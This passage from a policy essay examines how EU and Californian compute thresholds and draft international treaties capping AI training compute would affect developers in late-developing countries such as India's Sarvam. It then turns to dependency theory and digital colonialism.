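| InkubaLM (South Africa) | 0.4 billion × 2.4 billion | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | 17,000 times below | 1.7 million times below | 17 million times below |
| SEA-LION 7B (Singapore) | 7 billion × 0.98 trillion | 4.1 × 10²² | 2.4 times below | 240 times below | 2,400 times below |
| Sarvam 30B (India) | 2.4 billion × 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10²³ | 2.3 times above | 43 times below | 430 times below |
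| Sarvam 105B (India) | 10.3 billion × 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10²³ | 7.4 times above | 13 times below | 130 times below |
| Falcon 180B (UAE) | 180 billion × 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 38 times above | 2.6 times below | 26 times below |
| Metabrain (Saudi Arabia) | Epoch AI's estimate | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 110 times above | 1.1 times above | 9 times below |

These figures leave out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which count towards the legal thresholds. Sarvam has not published how much compute it used for them. Even if these stages doubled the 105B model's total, it would still be less than a sixth of 10²⁵. Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that Sarvam released an upgraded version in November 2026, but the upgrade would have had to use more than 12 times as much compute as the original run to reach the European threshold.

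Epoch's compute estimate for Metabrain is so close to 10²⁵, and marked as so imprecise, that the true figure could be on either side. Aramco is also an odd example of a latecomer, because it is one of the richest companies in the world and built the model largely for its own industry.

Epoch's list of all publicly known models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP had 33 entries in mid-2025. Sorted by the developer's home country, they were:

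| Country | Models at or above 10²⁵ | Of which estimated above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 2 |
| China | 4 | 0 |
| France | 2 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 0 |

The two models above 10²⁶ FLOP were xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch could not estimate the compute for several others, including OpenAI's o3, and found 22 more models that might have passed 10²⁵. Where developers publish too little, Epoch infers compute from test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could move a few models across a threshold, but it would not add any from India or Brazil to the list.

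So defenders of these laws are right that the heavier duties currently spare almost every developer in a late-developing country. But both open Sarvam models, which anyone in Europe can download, are above the 10²³ figure. Sarvam announced two more models in July 2026. *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026) gives them 7 billion and 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. If every parameter is active, the smaller model took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP to train and the larger about 8.4 × 10²³, so only the larger is above the figure.

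Sarvam's resulting obligations are modest. It released the 30B and 105B models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, according to Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B And 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (2026). If the Commission accepts that the models qualify for the open-source exemption, Sarvam needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. A company that kept its weights private would also have to appoint a representative in the EU and write the technical documents. These requirements are a nuisance for a small team, but they are hardly a reason not to train a model.

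### Renting the compute to cross a threshold

A threshold that is out of reach today may not stay there. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At a round price of $2 an hour, renting enough of them costs:

| Training compute | H100-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 70,000 | $140,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 million | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 70 million | $140 million |
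| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly Grok 4 | 350 million | $700 million |

These sums cover only the final training run, not failed experiments, data or salaries. They roughly match what is known about actual models. Epoch estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which would cost about $50 million at this price, and Amodei has said that training it cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

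Open Source For You mentions a $234 million funding round for Sarvam. About 6% of that money would pay for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 60%, which a start-up would be unwise to spend on a single attempt.

In July 2026 Sarvam promised a model with more than a trillion parameters within six months, according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. Its training compute could cross the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP or stay well below it, depending on how many of those parameters are active. If the proportion is the same as in Sarvam's 105B model, about 98 billion would be active, and training would cross the threshold at 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Sarvam used for its 30B model. With only 32 billion active, as in Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2, it would take 52 trillion tokens.

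A longer estimate needs a growth rate. If a developer's largest run grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait is

years to cross = ln(threshold ÷ current compute) ÷ ln(*g*)

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts growth in the world's largest training runs at 4.6 times a year. A slower rate of 2.6 comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which gives it as one year's growth in total AI computing capacity. Starting from Sarvam 105B in March 2026, these rates give:

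| Growth per year | Crosses 10²⁵ | Crosses 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 times | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 2.6 times | Late 2028 | Spring 2031 |

A start-up would struggle to sustain either rate without much more money. Two Gulf companies could move faster. Washington cleared each to buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks if used for nothing else. Whether such a company reaches the Californian threshold depends on how it chooses to use its chips.

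### A fixed number and a moving frontier

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was trained with about twice the compute of the European threshold. In 2025, Grok 4 used about 50 times the threshold. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, it will be around 2,000 times the threshold by late 2027. A fast-growing Sarvam would first reach the threshold around then and take on the same duties as the leading developers.

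More developers will be in this position. Epoch's median projection has about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10²⁵ figure, but that it had not committed to doing so. The Commission accepts in its FAQ that it must adjust the threshold when technology requires it.

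California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions so that they still identify developers at the frontier and those with ample resources. The department can only recommend changes, and lawmakers removed a provision from an earlier draft that would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation.

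A latecomer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations can also contest the presumption under European law. It would have a good case if its model were years behind, because the legal test compares it with the most advanced models. But it would have to prepare that case for officials in Brussels and meet the extra duties while they considered it.

Raising the threshold as the frontier advances would ease the burden on latecomers but weaken safety, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when better models exist. Algorithmic progress also increases the capability that a given amount of compute can produce each year. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking outperformed GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute, which is less than half the European threshold. In Sarvam's tests, its 105B model roughly matched a DeepSeek model from May 2025 in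 competition mathematics (88.3% against 87.5%) but trailed it at fixing software. The Sarvam model used about 1/28 of GPT-4's compute.

A regulator worried only about absolute danger might therefore want to lower the threshold over time, which would bring in developers the size of Falcon's or Sarvam's. The protection SB 53 gives latecomers is provisional. California's legislature stated in its findings that models from smaller companies behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that it may then need to pass more laws.

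Gupta and Reddie would replace compute thresholds with tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can design a toxic molecule or write a working cyberattack. This would help a latecomer with a harmless model, however much compute the model took. But Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that central evaluation could become a bottleneck that favours those with privileged access to testing, and they propose that American government institutions run it. An Indian developer might therefore prefer a compute threshold, since it can calculate its own compute use.

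### Building on someone else's model

Most developers in late-developing countries will adapt an open-weight model rather than train a large one from scratch, and the European rules for this are generous. A company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. *European commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach that level.

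Further training of an existing model usually falls far below the threshold. For one of its later SEA-LION models, AI Singapore trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 200 billion more tokens, mostly to improve its Southeast Asian languages. Meta had used about 15 trillion tokens. The number of parameters did not change, so the added compute was about 1/75 of the original (0.2 ÷ 15).

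The EU rule for companies that modify an existing model is stricter when the original developer keeps its compute secret. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that cannot know or estimate the original compute must use a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it does not. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 200 billion extra tokens takes 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, which exceeds the lower threshold of 3.3 × 10²² even though it may be about 1% of the original training compute. A latecomer could therefore acquire duties because a larger company did not publish its compute figure. The Commission softens this by requiring the latecomer to document only its own changes.

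SB 53 seems not to cover developers who only adapt existing models. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on a frontier model to meet the threshold. A start-up in Nairobi that fine-tunes a 10²⁶-operation model on a few dozen chips has not used that much compute itself.

Customers who only rent a frontier model have no duties under either threshold. In Europe they should benefit, because developers must tell companies that build on their models what those models can and cannot do. The rules may still affect them through higher prices or contract terms that forbid certain uses. An open-source model also loses its exemption once it has systemic risk, which could make companies less willing to release the large models that latecomers rely on. Chinese companies have so far continued to release theirs.

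For a Kenyan company that sells hiring software to European employers, the rules on high-risk uses will matter far more than the compute threshold. These rules apply regardless of compute, so even a tiny model can fall under them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), they now take effect in two stages, in December 2027 and August 2028.

### What holds developers back now

Sarvam trained its models entirely in India on computing power from the government's IndiaAI Mission, which allotted the company 4,096 H100s in 2025. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would need 71 days for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and almost two years for 10²⁶. Unreliable clusters can take longer, and NVIDIA, which supplies the chips, describes Sarvam's early clusters as unreliable during month-long training runs.

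Electricity is a smaller problem in India than in much of Africa. Roughly 50,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in two months, and they would draw about 70 megawatts, counting servers and cooling. That is around 1.5% of the power Nigeria's national grid typically delivers to more than 200 million people, and a training cluster needs a steady supply.

Skilled staff are harder to count. Few people have trained a frontier model, and most of them work for companies that can pay far more than an Indian start-up or an African university. Sarvam has opened an office in San Francisco and hired a former Mistral researcher, Devendra Singh Chaplot, as an adviser on its frontier models.

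Capital matters most because it can buy the rest. Epoch's median projection is that the hardware for the largest training run will cost $200 billion by 2030. Its conservative scenario is $30 billion, which is still more than 100 times Sarvam's funding round. No plausible change to the European or Californian thresholds would close that gap.

The legal burden can still matter to a developer with a smaller goal, such as a good national model trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the European safety duties require ten specialists at $200,000 a year each. That $2 million is 0.3% of the rental cost of a run like Grok 4's, but 14% of the cost of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the price of compute fell by 30% a year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $3.4 million in 2030, and the same duties would add about 60% to it. Gupta and Reddie's argument about size is strongest for developers like this, and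 it gets stronger the longer the threshold stays fixed.

The fines can also weigh more heavily on small companies. The European maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so every company with a turnover below €500 million faces the same €15 million ceiling. That is about the cost of a training run of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and is unlikely to impose the maximum on a start-up. California's revenue test deals with small companies more directly, but it counts affiliates' revenue, so it would not help a laboratory controlled by a rich conglomerate or oil company.

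The European timetable also favours older models. Developers that had a model on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply. Nearly all the models on Epoch's list that were available in Europe qualify for this delay, but a latecomer's first large model does not. The advantage is small, because companies replace their models quickly and the leaders' new models get no delay either.

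Developers outside Europe had little say in these rules. The Commission held a month-long public consultation on its guidelines in 2025, and anyone could respond. It then showed a draft to the EU's member governments, which gave European officials a hearing that Indian or Kenyan officials did not have. In Europe, Sarvam is subject to rules that others made, though they place little burden on it.

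### When other governments copy the thresholds

Sarvam can avoid the European Act by staying out of Europe, but it would lose customers. If India adopted the same thresholds, Sarvam could not avoid them by staying out of India. A copied law would also cover companies that have no plans to export, and an agency with a few technical staff would have to judge their safety tests. LaForge's warning about heavy reporting rules in Nairobi and Brasília applies much better to copied laws than to the European Act itself.

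The effect would depend on which parts a government copied. A 10²³ threshold without the open-source exemption would require the full set of documents for most serious national models, including Sarvam's. A 10²⁶ threshold with a revenue test would affect almost nobody outside the United States and China for several years. South Korea, which industrialised late and has large AI companies of its own, set the threshold for safety duties under its AI Basic Act at 10²⁶, ten times the equivalent European threshold.

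## Draft treaties that would cap the size of AI training

Some researchers want a treaty that would go further than the European and Californian laws by banning AI training above a fixed size anywhere in the world. No government has adopted one, so the drafts can only show whom such a treaty would bind.

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that aims to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would set no ceiling, but would let countries import large numbers of advanced chips only if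 they had certified rules for frontier AI. In *India's AI Gambit*, Sundeep Waslekar wants India to lead the Global South in proposing a ceiling of 10²⁸ FLOP. He heads a think tank, the Strategic Foresight Group, and does not speak for the Indian government.

### The height of the cap

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP in proposed treaties, generally lower than those in domestic law. One draft it reviewed, by Tolga Bilge, would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would regulate training from 10²¹ FLOP and ban it above 10²⁴.

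The table compares these limits with India's Sarvam 105B, which took about 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and xAI's Grok 4, which took roughly 5 × 10²⁶.

| Limit in FLOP | What applies above it | Sarvam 105B | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Developer must show safeguards (Miotti) | 740 times above | 500,000 times above |
| 10²² | American and Chinese approval (Scher and colleagues) | 74 times above | 50,000 times above |
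| 10²³ | Only a joint laboratory may train (Bilge) | 7.4 times above | 5,000 times above |
| 10²⁴ | Ban (Miotti; Scher and colleagues) | 1.3 times below | 500 times above |
| 10²⁶ | National oversight, no ban (Belfield) | 130 times below | 5 times above |
| 10²⁸ | Ban (Waslekar) | 13,000 times below | 20 times below |

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would let Sarvam train its current model again, but not one that needed 40% more compute. No Indian developer would reach a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP for years.

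Scher and colleagues at MIRI set a much lower cap than Waslekar because they fear different things. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, so they set the limit low, with a margin for better algorithms. Waslekar wants to restrain only companies seeking "unchecked dominance" and sets his cap well above what he expected GPT-5 to need. His treaty would permit runs 10,000 times too large if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, while theirs would stop India at a model that few people consider a threat if they are wrong.

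### What the MIRI draft asks of other countries

A company in Bangalore that wanted to repeat the Sarvam run would need inspectors from the United States and China on site and written approval from both, as required for any run above 10²² FLOP. The company would also have to open its training code and data to the agreement's technical staff and use only methods on an approved list. India, which justified its nuclear tests partly by the threat from China, would give Chinese officials a veto over its national models.

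The United States and China would form the Executive Council that runs the agreement. The council would decide by consensus, and only it could amend the text. Other members could attend a review conference every three years and suggest amendments, which the council could reject. Scher and colleagues think the council may later admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", which would favour countries that are already strong. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) likewise describes an agreement between the two leaders that other nations would join later.

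Anyone whose chips exceed 16 H100s in computing power or memory (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would have to keep them at a declared site under constant monitoring. A cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an owner below the threshold could not easily break the ban in secret. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work.

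The chip limit would make open-weight models less useful to countries seeking independence. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, too little for Moonshot's Kimi K3 even if engineers store its parameters at half the precision. A ministry that ran K3 on its own machines would therefore have to put them in a monitored site. The monitoring could include switches that let the council turn chips off remotely if it could not verify their use.

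The terms on chipmaking are harsher. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but buying the machines that make them would require the consent of both the United States and China. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, and the draft restricts research into better chips and better ways of making them. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build a chip industry under the agreement's protection and then leave. The worry is reasonable, but the rule would make it very hard for India or Brazil to build the kind of chip industry that Taiwan and South Korea already have.

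Countries that stayed out would normally get no AI chips or chipmaking machines from members, and would face export controls on other advanced chips. If any country, inside or outside the agreement, seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training run above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a country that trained a model slightly larger than Sarvam's could be accused of endangering humanity.

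Scher and colleagues defend this severity by citing estimates of around a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and argue that no government would accept that risk from a nuclear plant. They also argue that a halt must cover every country to work. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next country would probably take a couple of years if China stopped too.

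In a post on the forum LessWrong, the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that an agreement can be effective before every country adopts it, because a coalition that controls chips, chip factories and cloud access can deter and detect violators. This is consistent with the argument that the halt has to reach every country, since it can apply to countries that have not agreed to it. That is a serious problem for the draft's fairness, because a latecomer that refused to join would lose access to chips and still be subject to the cap.

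### A line by date

The MIRI draft would ban new models above the cap but let owners keep using old ones. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and there are certainly more now. The United Arab Emirates' Falcon 180B and Saudi Arabia's Metabrain are above that threshold. India's Sarvam 105B is just below it, so India would miss the cut-off date, as it did under the nuclear treaty.

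Owning an old large model is worth little. Falcon 180B, for example, dates from 2023, and anyone can download it. Closed frontier models are valuable because their owners could sell access for as long as the halt lasted, and no newcomer could legally train a model to match them.

This line would be softer than the nuclear one in two ways. First, the leaders would have to stop too, whereas the five nuclear powers kept improving their arsenals. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, which is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that such rules are a pretext for keeping rivals down. Second, latecomers could keep the open-weight models they had already downloaded, the best of which are only months behind the frontier. The draft would allow further training of old models with up to 10²³ FLOP, but would require approval above 10²².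 Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 200 billion additional tokens of local-language text takes 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under the level that requires approval.

So the date would divide countries much more sharply as makers of AI than as users of it. A compute cap alone would not keep them divided for ever, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the time before a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match Grok 4 would be

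ln(5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁴) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 5.7 years

The estimate for Grok 4 is very uncertain, but even a large error would change the answer by only a year or two. A patient latecomer could in principle catch up with the old frontier while obeying the cap.

The MIRI draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. The case for this restriction is strong, because if algorithms kept improving, inspectors would have to watch clusters one-third as large each year, until an ordinary home computer could train a dangerous model. But the restriction would also make the leaders' temporary advantage a lasting one. It would stop latecomers from making up for a shortage of chips with ingenuity, as Chinese companies have done under American export controls.

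Miotti's draft treaty would forbid countries to train, possess or use models above 10²⁴ FLOP, whenever the models were trained, so the leading countries would have had to give up GPT-4. This treats early and late arrivals alike, but it would be much harder to achieve than a cap on new models only. Companies would have to withdraw their main products, people in poorer countries would lose access to them too, and nobody could recall the open-weight models already released.

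The 2023 draft would also give latecomers more say. All members would meet at least once a year to review the ban's threshold, and each government would regulate its own smaller models. However, the lower threshold of 10²¹ FLOP is strict, since training Singapore's SEA-LION 7B took about 40 times that much compute.

### Chips for certified countries

Belfield starts from the American chip controls and asks how they could provide access as well as restrict it. He proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor whether countries met them and promote access to AI. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. A country that failed could try again after changing its rules.

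Belfield's proposal is better for latecomers than the 2025 American rationing plan, whose caps applied regardless of what laws a country passed. It is also narrow, since he estimates that the most advanced AI chips are less than 1% of high-end chips, and he would leave small-scale computing alone. Sarvam trained its current models with far less than the 10²⁶ FLOP at which he expects national oversight to begin.

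The agreement would control a country's chip supply as well as its largest training runs. A government that wanted thousands of chips only to run existing models for its schools and hospitals might still need a certified regulator for frontier models, even if nobody in the country was building them. The agency's standards, which do not yet exist, would determine whether this is a small formality or a serious obstacle. Carnegie Endowment (2024) recorded a worry among representatives of the Global South that export controls, licensing requirements and a lack of compute could hold their countries back.

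The scheme would need only a few countries to work. Belfield lists the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as controlling the chip supply chain. Because new chips quickly make old ones obsolete, a country could not stockpile enough to ignore these five for long. He thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. An Indian or Brazilian regulator might therefore have to meet standards written by other governments, much as India once faced the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules.

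Belfield concedes that critics may call the agreement arrogant and object that it divides countries unfairly, as they do with the nuclear treaty. He expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their imports. He answers that the chip controls already exist and both American parties support them, so the realistic comparison is with export controls that offer no path to approval. The argument works well for China, which faced a near-total ban on the best chips when he wrote, but less well for a country that can buy them today without a certificate.

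He also explores a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading Western companies would carry out the largest training runs. The allies he names are rich democracies, including South Korea and Taiwan but not India, Brazil or any African country. Combined with the chip agreement, such a project could leave most late-developing countries with access to frontier models but no part in making them.

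### A cap that only the leaders would reach

Waslekar presents his "AI of Humanity Agreement" as an inverse of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The cap would apply to every country, but he says that in practice it would exclude only a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese. He argues that India is more likely to run short of money, energy, chips and skilled people than to reach the limit. If H100s rent for $2 an hour each, one training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would cost about $14 billion.

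In 2025, Waslekar described the cap as 100,000 times the compute used to train Indian models. It is now about 13,000 times the compute used for Sarvam's larger model. If the world's largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year from Grok 4 onward, they will reach the cap around mid-2027. Sarvam would reach it in 2032 at the same rate, or in early 2036 at 2.6-fold a year. Waslekar wants the cap to last ten years at first, with reviews every five, so latecomers would have most of that time to narrow the gap with leaders who could no longer increase their training compute.

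The design is close to ideal for latecomers, but its safety benefit is doubtful because it would limit the size of companies' data centres more than the abilities of their models. The leaders could train models with up to 20 times the compute of Grok 4 and keep improving their algorithms after reaching the cap. If the threefold yearly gain continued for the full ten years, matching a run at the cap with today's algorithms would take about 59,000 times as much compute.

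Waslekar acknowledges that experts would have to validate the number. A lower cap, or one that fell as algorithms improved, would reduce the danger but reach latecomers sooner. A treaty could instead apply its strictest duties only to named companies. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) models this approach on the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards only for certain banks whose failure would do wide damage. A start-up in Nairobi would then have no such duties until it became large enough to matter. ICT4Peace also counts 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that belong to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance, so a treaty that needed all of them to sign would be far from agreement.

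### How long the halt lasts

A five-year halt and an indefinite one can affect latecomers quite differently, even with the same cap. Suppose governments froze training at Grok 4's level of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 670 times the compute used to train Sarvam 105B. If Sarvam's largest run grew 4.6-fold a year, it would reach the cap in about 4.3 years, while the leaders remained at the cap. At 2.6-fold annual growth, it would need 6.8 years. A five-year freeze at the frontier could therefore help a well-funded latecomer catch up.

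Sarvam would reach a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten weeks at the faster rate and then have to wait with everyone else. When the halt ended, the leaders would still have more chips, money and experienced staff. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that developers who are confident a halt will expire could use the time to prepare for a burst of activity, which would again favour the richest.

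If a treaty has no end date, larger training runs never resume. The leaders get no further ahead, which a country that expects to fall behind might welcome, but latecomers never get to build what the leaders built. The MIRI draft has unlimited duration, though Scher and colleagues intend it to end when AI is safe enough, perhaps after decades. Their suggested conditions include a long record of success in making AI systems reliably pursue human aims, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. The United States and China would decide whether these conditions had been met.

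Finke surveyed eight major arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified the conditions under which it would end entirely. Most describe only how a dissatisfied country may leave. Latecomers have reason to want a treaty to state when it will end, since members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty later extended it indefinitely.

Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. Latecomers would know when the decision was due, and those that had signed would have a say in it. But if unanimity seemed unlikely, Finke would consider letting a chosen group of members decide, and latecomers outside that group would lose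 their say.

Finke's exit clause is less favourable to late-developing countries. He imagines that the NATO countries and China have signed, and that a country outside the agreement, once far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap. Members could then withdraw on four months' notice, a period chosen because a company has built a frontier data centre in about that time. He writes that they "should at least have enough time to stay ahead of the non-signatory". Finke worries that countries will not sign if an outsider could overtake them, and he would drop the clause if no such outsider existed. Even so, the clause would let the leading countries abandon the cap once a latecomer reached the frontier.

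The MIRI draft makes leaving far harder. A country must give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still be attacked after leaving if it seemed to be building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues fear that one departure would set off a race. The rule also applies to the United States and China, but other members would find it much easier to enforce against Brazil than against either of them.

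### What latecomers would receive

All of these drafts set numerical limits but describe the benefits to a latecomer only in general terms. Miotti devotes one sentence to benefits, in which countries promise to collaborate in good faith so that the gains from safe AI reach the whole world. He does not set a budget or deadline, or assign the task to an institution. The nuclear treaty's promise to share peaceful technology was at least as strong, but it fell well short in practice.

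The MIRI draft would give members more permission than help. They could buy chips, run existing models under supervision and develop AI for uses such as medicine, but they could use models trained by others only if the owners allowed it. Scher and colleagues describe the ability to make and own chips "without a protective response from other states" as a positive incentive to join. A country that can already buy chips legally would see this as keeping what it has. In an appendix on how such an agreement might develop, Scher and colleagues mention pooling resources so that countries could benefit from AI without building everything themselves, but they do not include this in the treaty text.

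Belfield goes further by making access part of his agency's purpose, alongside safety. The agency could help countries with skills and computing infrastructure and support joint projects for the public good, but this would depend on its budget, for which he proposes no figure. He does mention French proposals for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. It would be easier to hold a government to either of these.

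Waslekar offers the most specific benefits: a neutral international laboratory for science, health and climate research, and training centres in India, Brazil and South Africa. He does not settle who would pay for them. A latecomer negotiating any of these treaties could ask for benefits as precise as the limits, such as a stated number of chip-hours each year, and for the right to exceed the cap if the leaders failed to deliver them. The MIRI draft could not include that right, because it rests on the belief that a single dangerous training run anywhere could be fatal. Under that draft, a country that did not receive its benefits would need another way to enforce the bargain, such as money that the leaders had paid in advance.

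## Dependency theory, digital colonialism and the AI supply chain

Most late-developing countries would be short of money, chips and skilled people whatever the AI rules. Dependency theory tries to explain why shortages like these last. Latin American economists and sociologists developed it between the late 1940s and the 1970s. They argued that rich and poor countries hold different positions in a single world economy, and that these positions help keep poor countries behind. Many writers who now call AI a form of colonialism build on this idea.

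### Prebisch on the price of raw materials

Dependency theory starts with the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch, who was writing for the UN's new commission on Latin America. His *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems* (1950) divided the world into industrial centres and a periphery that sold them food and raw materials. According to the trade theory of his day, the periphery had no reason to industrialise, because factory goods would get cheaper as factories became more productive, and a coffee grower would share the gain by buying them.

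Prebisch replied that prices had moved the other way. He relied on a 1949 UN study, which used British import and export prices to show how many manufactured goods a fixed quantity of raw materials would buy. With 1876–80 set at 100, that amount fell to about 86 shortly before the First World War and 62 in 1931–35. He admitted that the price indexes ignored improvements in the quality of manufactures, which probably makes the fall look larger than it was.

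He explained the loss with an invented example. A finished product is half raw material and half factory work, and everything starts at 100. Productivity then rises by 20% in raw materials and by 60% in factories.

| | Productivity | Goods they can buy if prices fall with costs | Goods they can buy if factory incomes rise by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-material producers | 120 | 140 | 112 |
| Industrial producers | 160 | 140 | 168 |

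In the last column, raw-material producers' incomes rise by 20%, in line with their productivity, but most of the benefit of that higher productivity goes to the industrial countries.

Prebisch thought booms and slumps produced this result. In a boom, factory workers in the centre won higher wages. In the slump that followed, they resisted cuts, so businesses pushed the losses on to their suppliers. Workers on plantations and in mines had weaker organisations and had to accept lower pay, so each cycle widened the gap.

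Hans Singer published a similar argument in the same month, May 1950. John Toye and Richard Toye, in *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis*, define the joint thesis as a long-run fall in the price of raw materials relative to manufactures. Later evidence supports a weaker version. In 2010 David Harvey and colleagues, using price records going back up to four centuries, found a long-run decline in the relative prices of 11 of 25 commodities and a long-run rise in none.

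Prebisch wanted Latin America to industrialise while continuing to export, and warned against building factories just to be self-sufficient. Unlike List, he did not accuse the leading economies of kicking away the ladder. He wrote that modern techniques were available to anyone with the capacity and perseverance to learn them. American chip controls are harsher than the conditions he described because they also withhold equipment.

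### Cardoso and Faletto on local partners

The historian Joseph Love traces the Latin American dependency tradition directly to Prebisch. Its best-known book is *Dependency and development in Latin America*, by the Brazilian sociologist Fernando Henrique Cardoso, who later became president of Brazil, and the Chilean sociologist Enzo Faletto. Cardoso and Faletto (1979) argued that foreign power works through people inside the dependent country. Some local groups "sustain dependency ties" because they profit from them, as large landowners often did, while other groups resist.

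Cardoso and Faletto also distinguished a country's industrial progress from its control over decisions. Argentina and Brazil had begun to make their own capital goods, the machines that other factories use, but foreigners still controlled their industry. China, Cuba and Egypt had gained some control over their own affairs without becoming rich. Cardoso and Faletto did not expect latecomers to retrace the leaders' path, because the leaders had industrialised when no country was ahead of them.

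By this standard, a country can have a booming AI industry and still be dependent. Abu Dhabi's government cloud is an example. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the American think tank CNAS, puts the cloud's budget at $3.54 billion and its size at more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. The American company Oracle operates it, with infrastructure from the local company G42. The emirate keeps its data at home and G42 gets the business, but the US government decides whether the emirate can get more chips.

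### From raw materials to data

Michael Kwet's account of digital technology is the closest to dependency theory. His 2019 article, whose abstract appears in Statewatch's *The new issue of Race and Class*, uses South Africa to argue that American multinationals exercise "imperial control" over software, hardware and network connections, and that this control leads to other forms of domination. Kwet's *Digital colonialism* presents this as the evolution of American empire.

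In *Data Colonialism*, Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias use similar language for a different process, a new kind of appropriation that happens wherever people or things connect to a network. Unlike oil, data does not exist in nature, so companies have to create it by turning daily life into records. *Data Colonialism* compares this with the seizure of resources under historical colonialism. In *Making data colonialism liveable*, they defend the comparison, arguing that it draws attention to people's subjection and to the companies' claim to superior knowledge, which resembles the one colonisers made.

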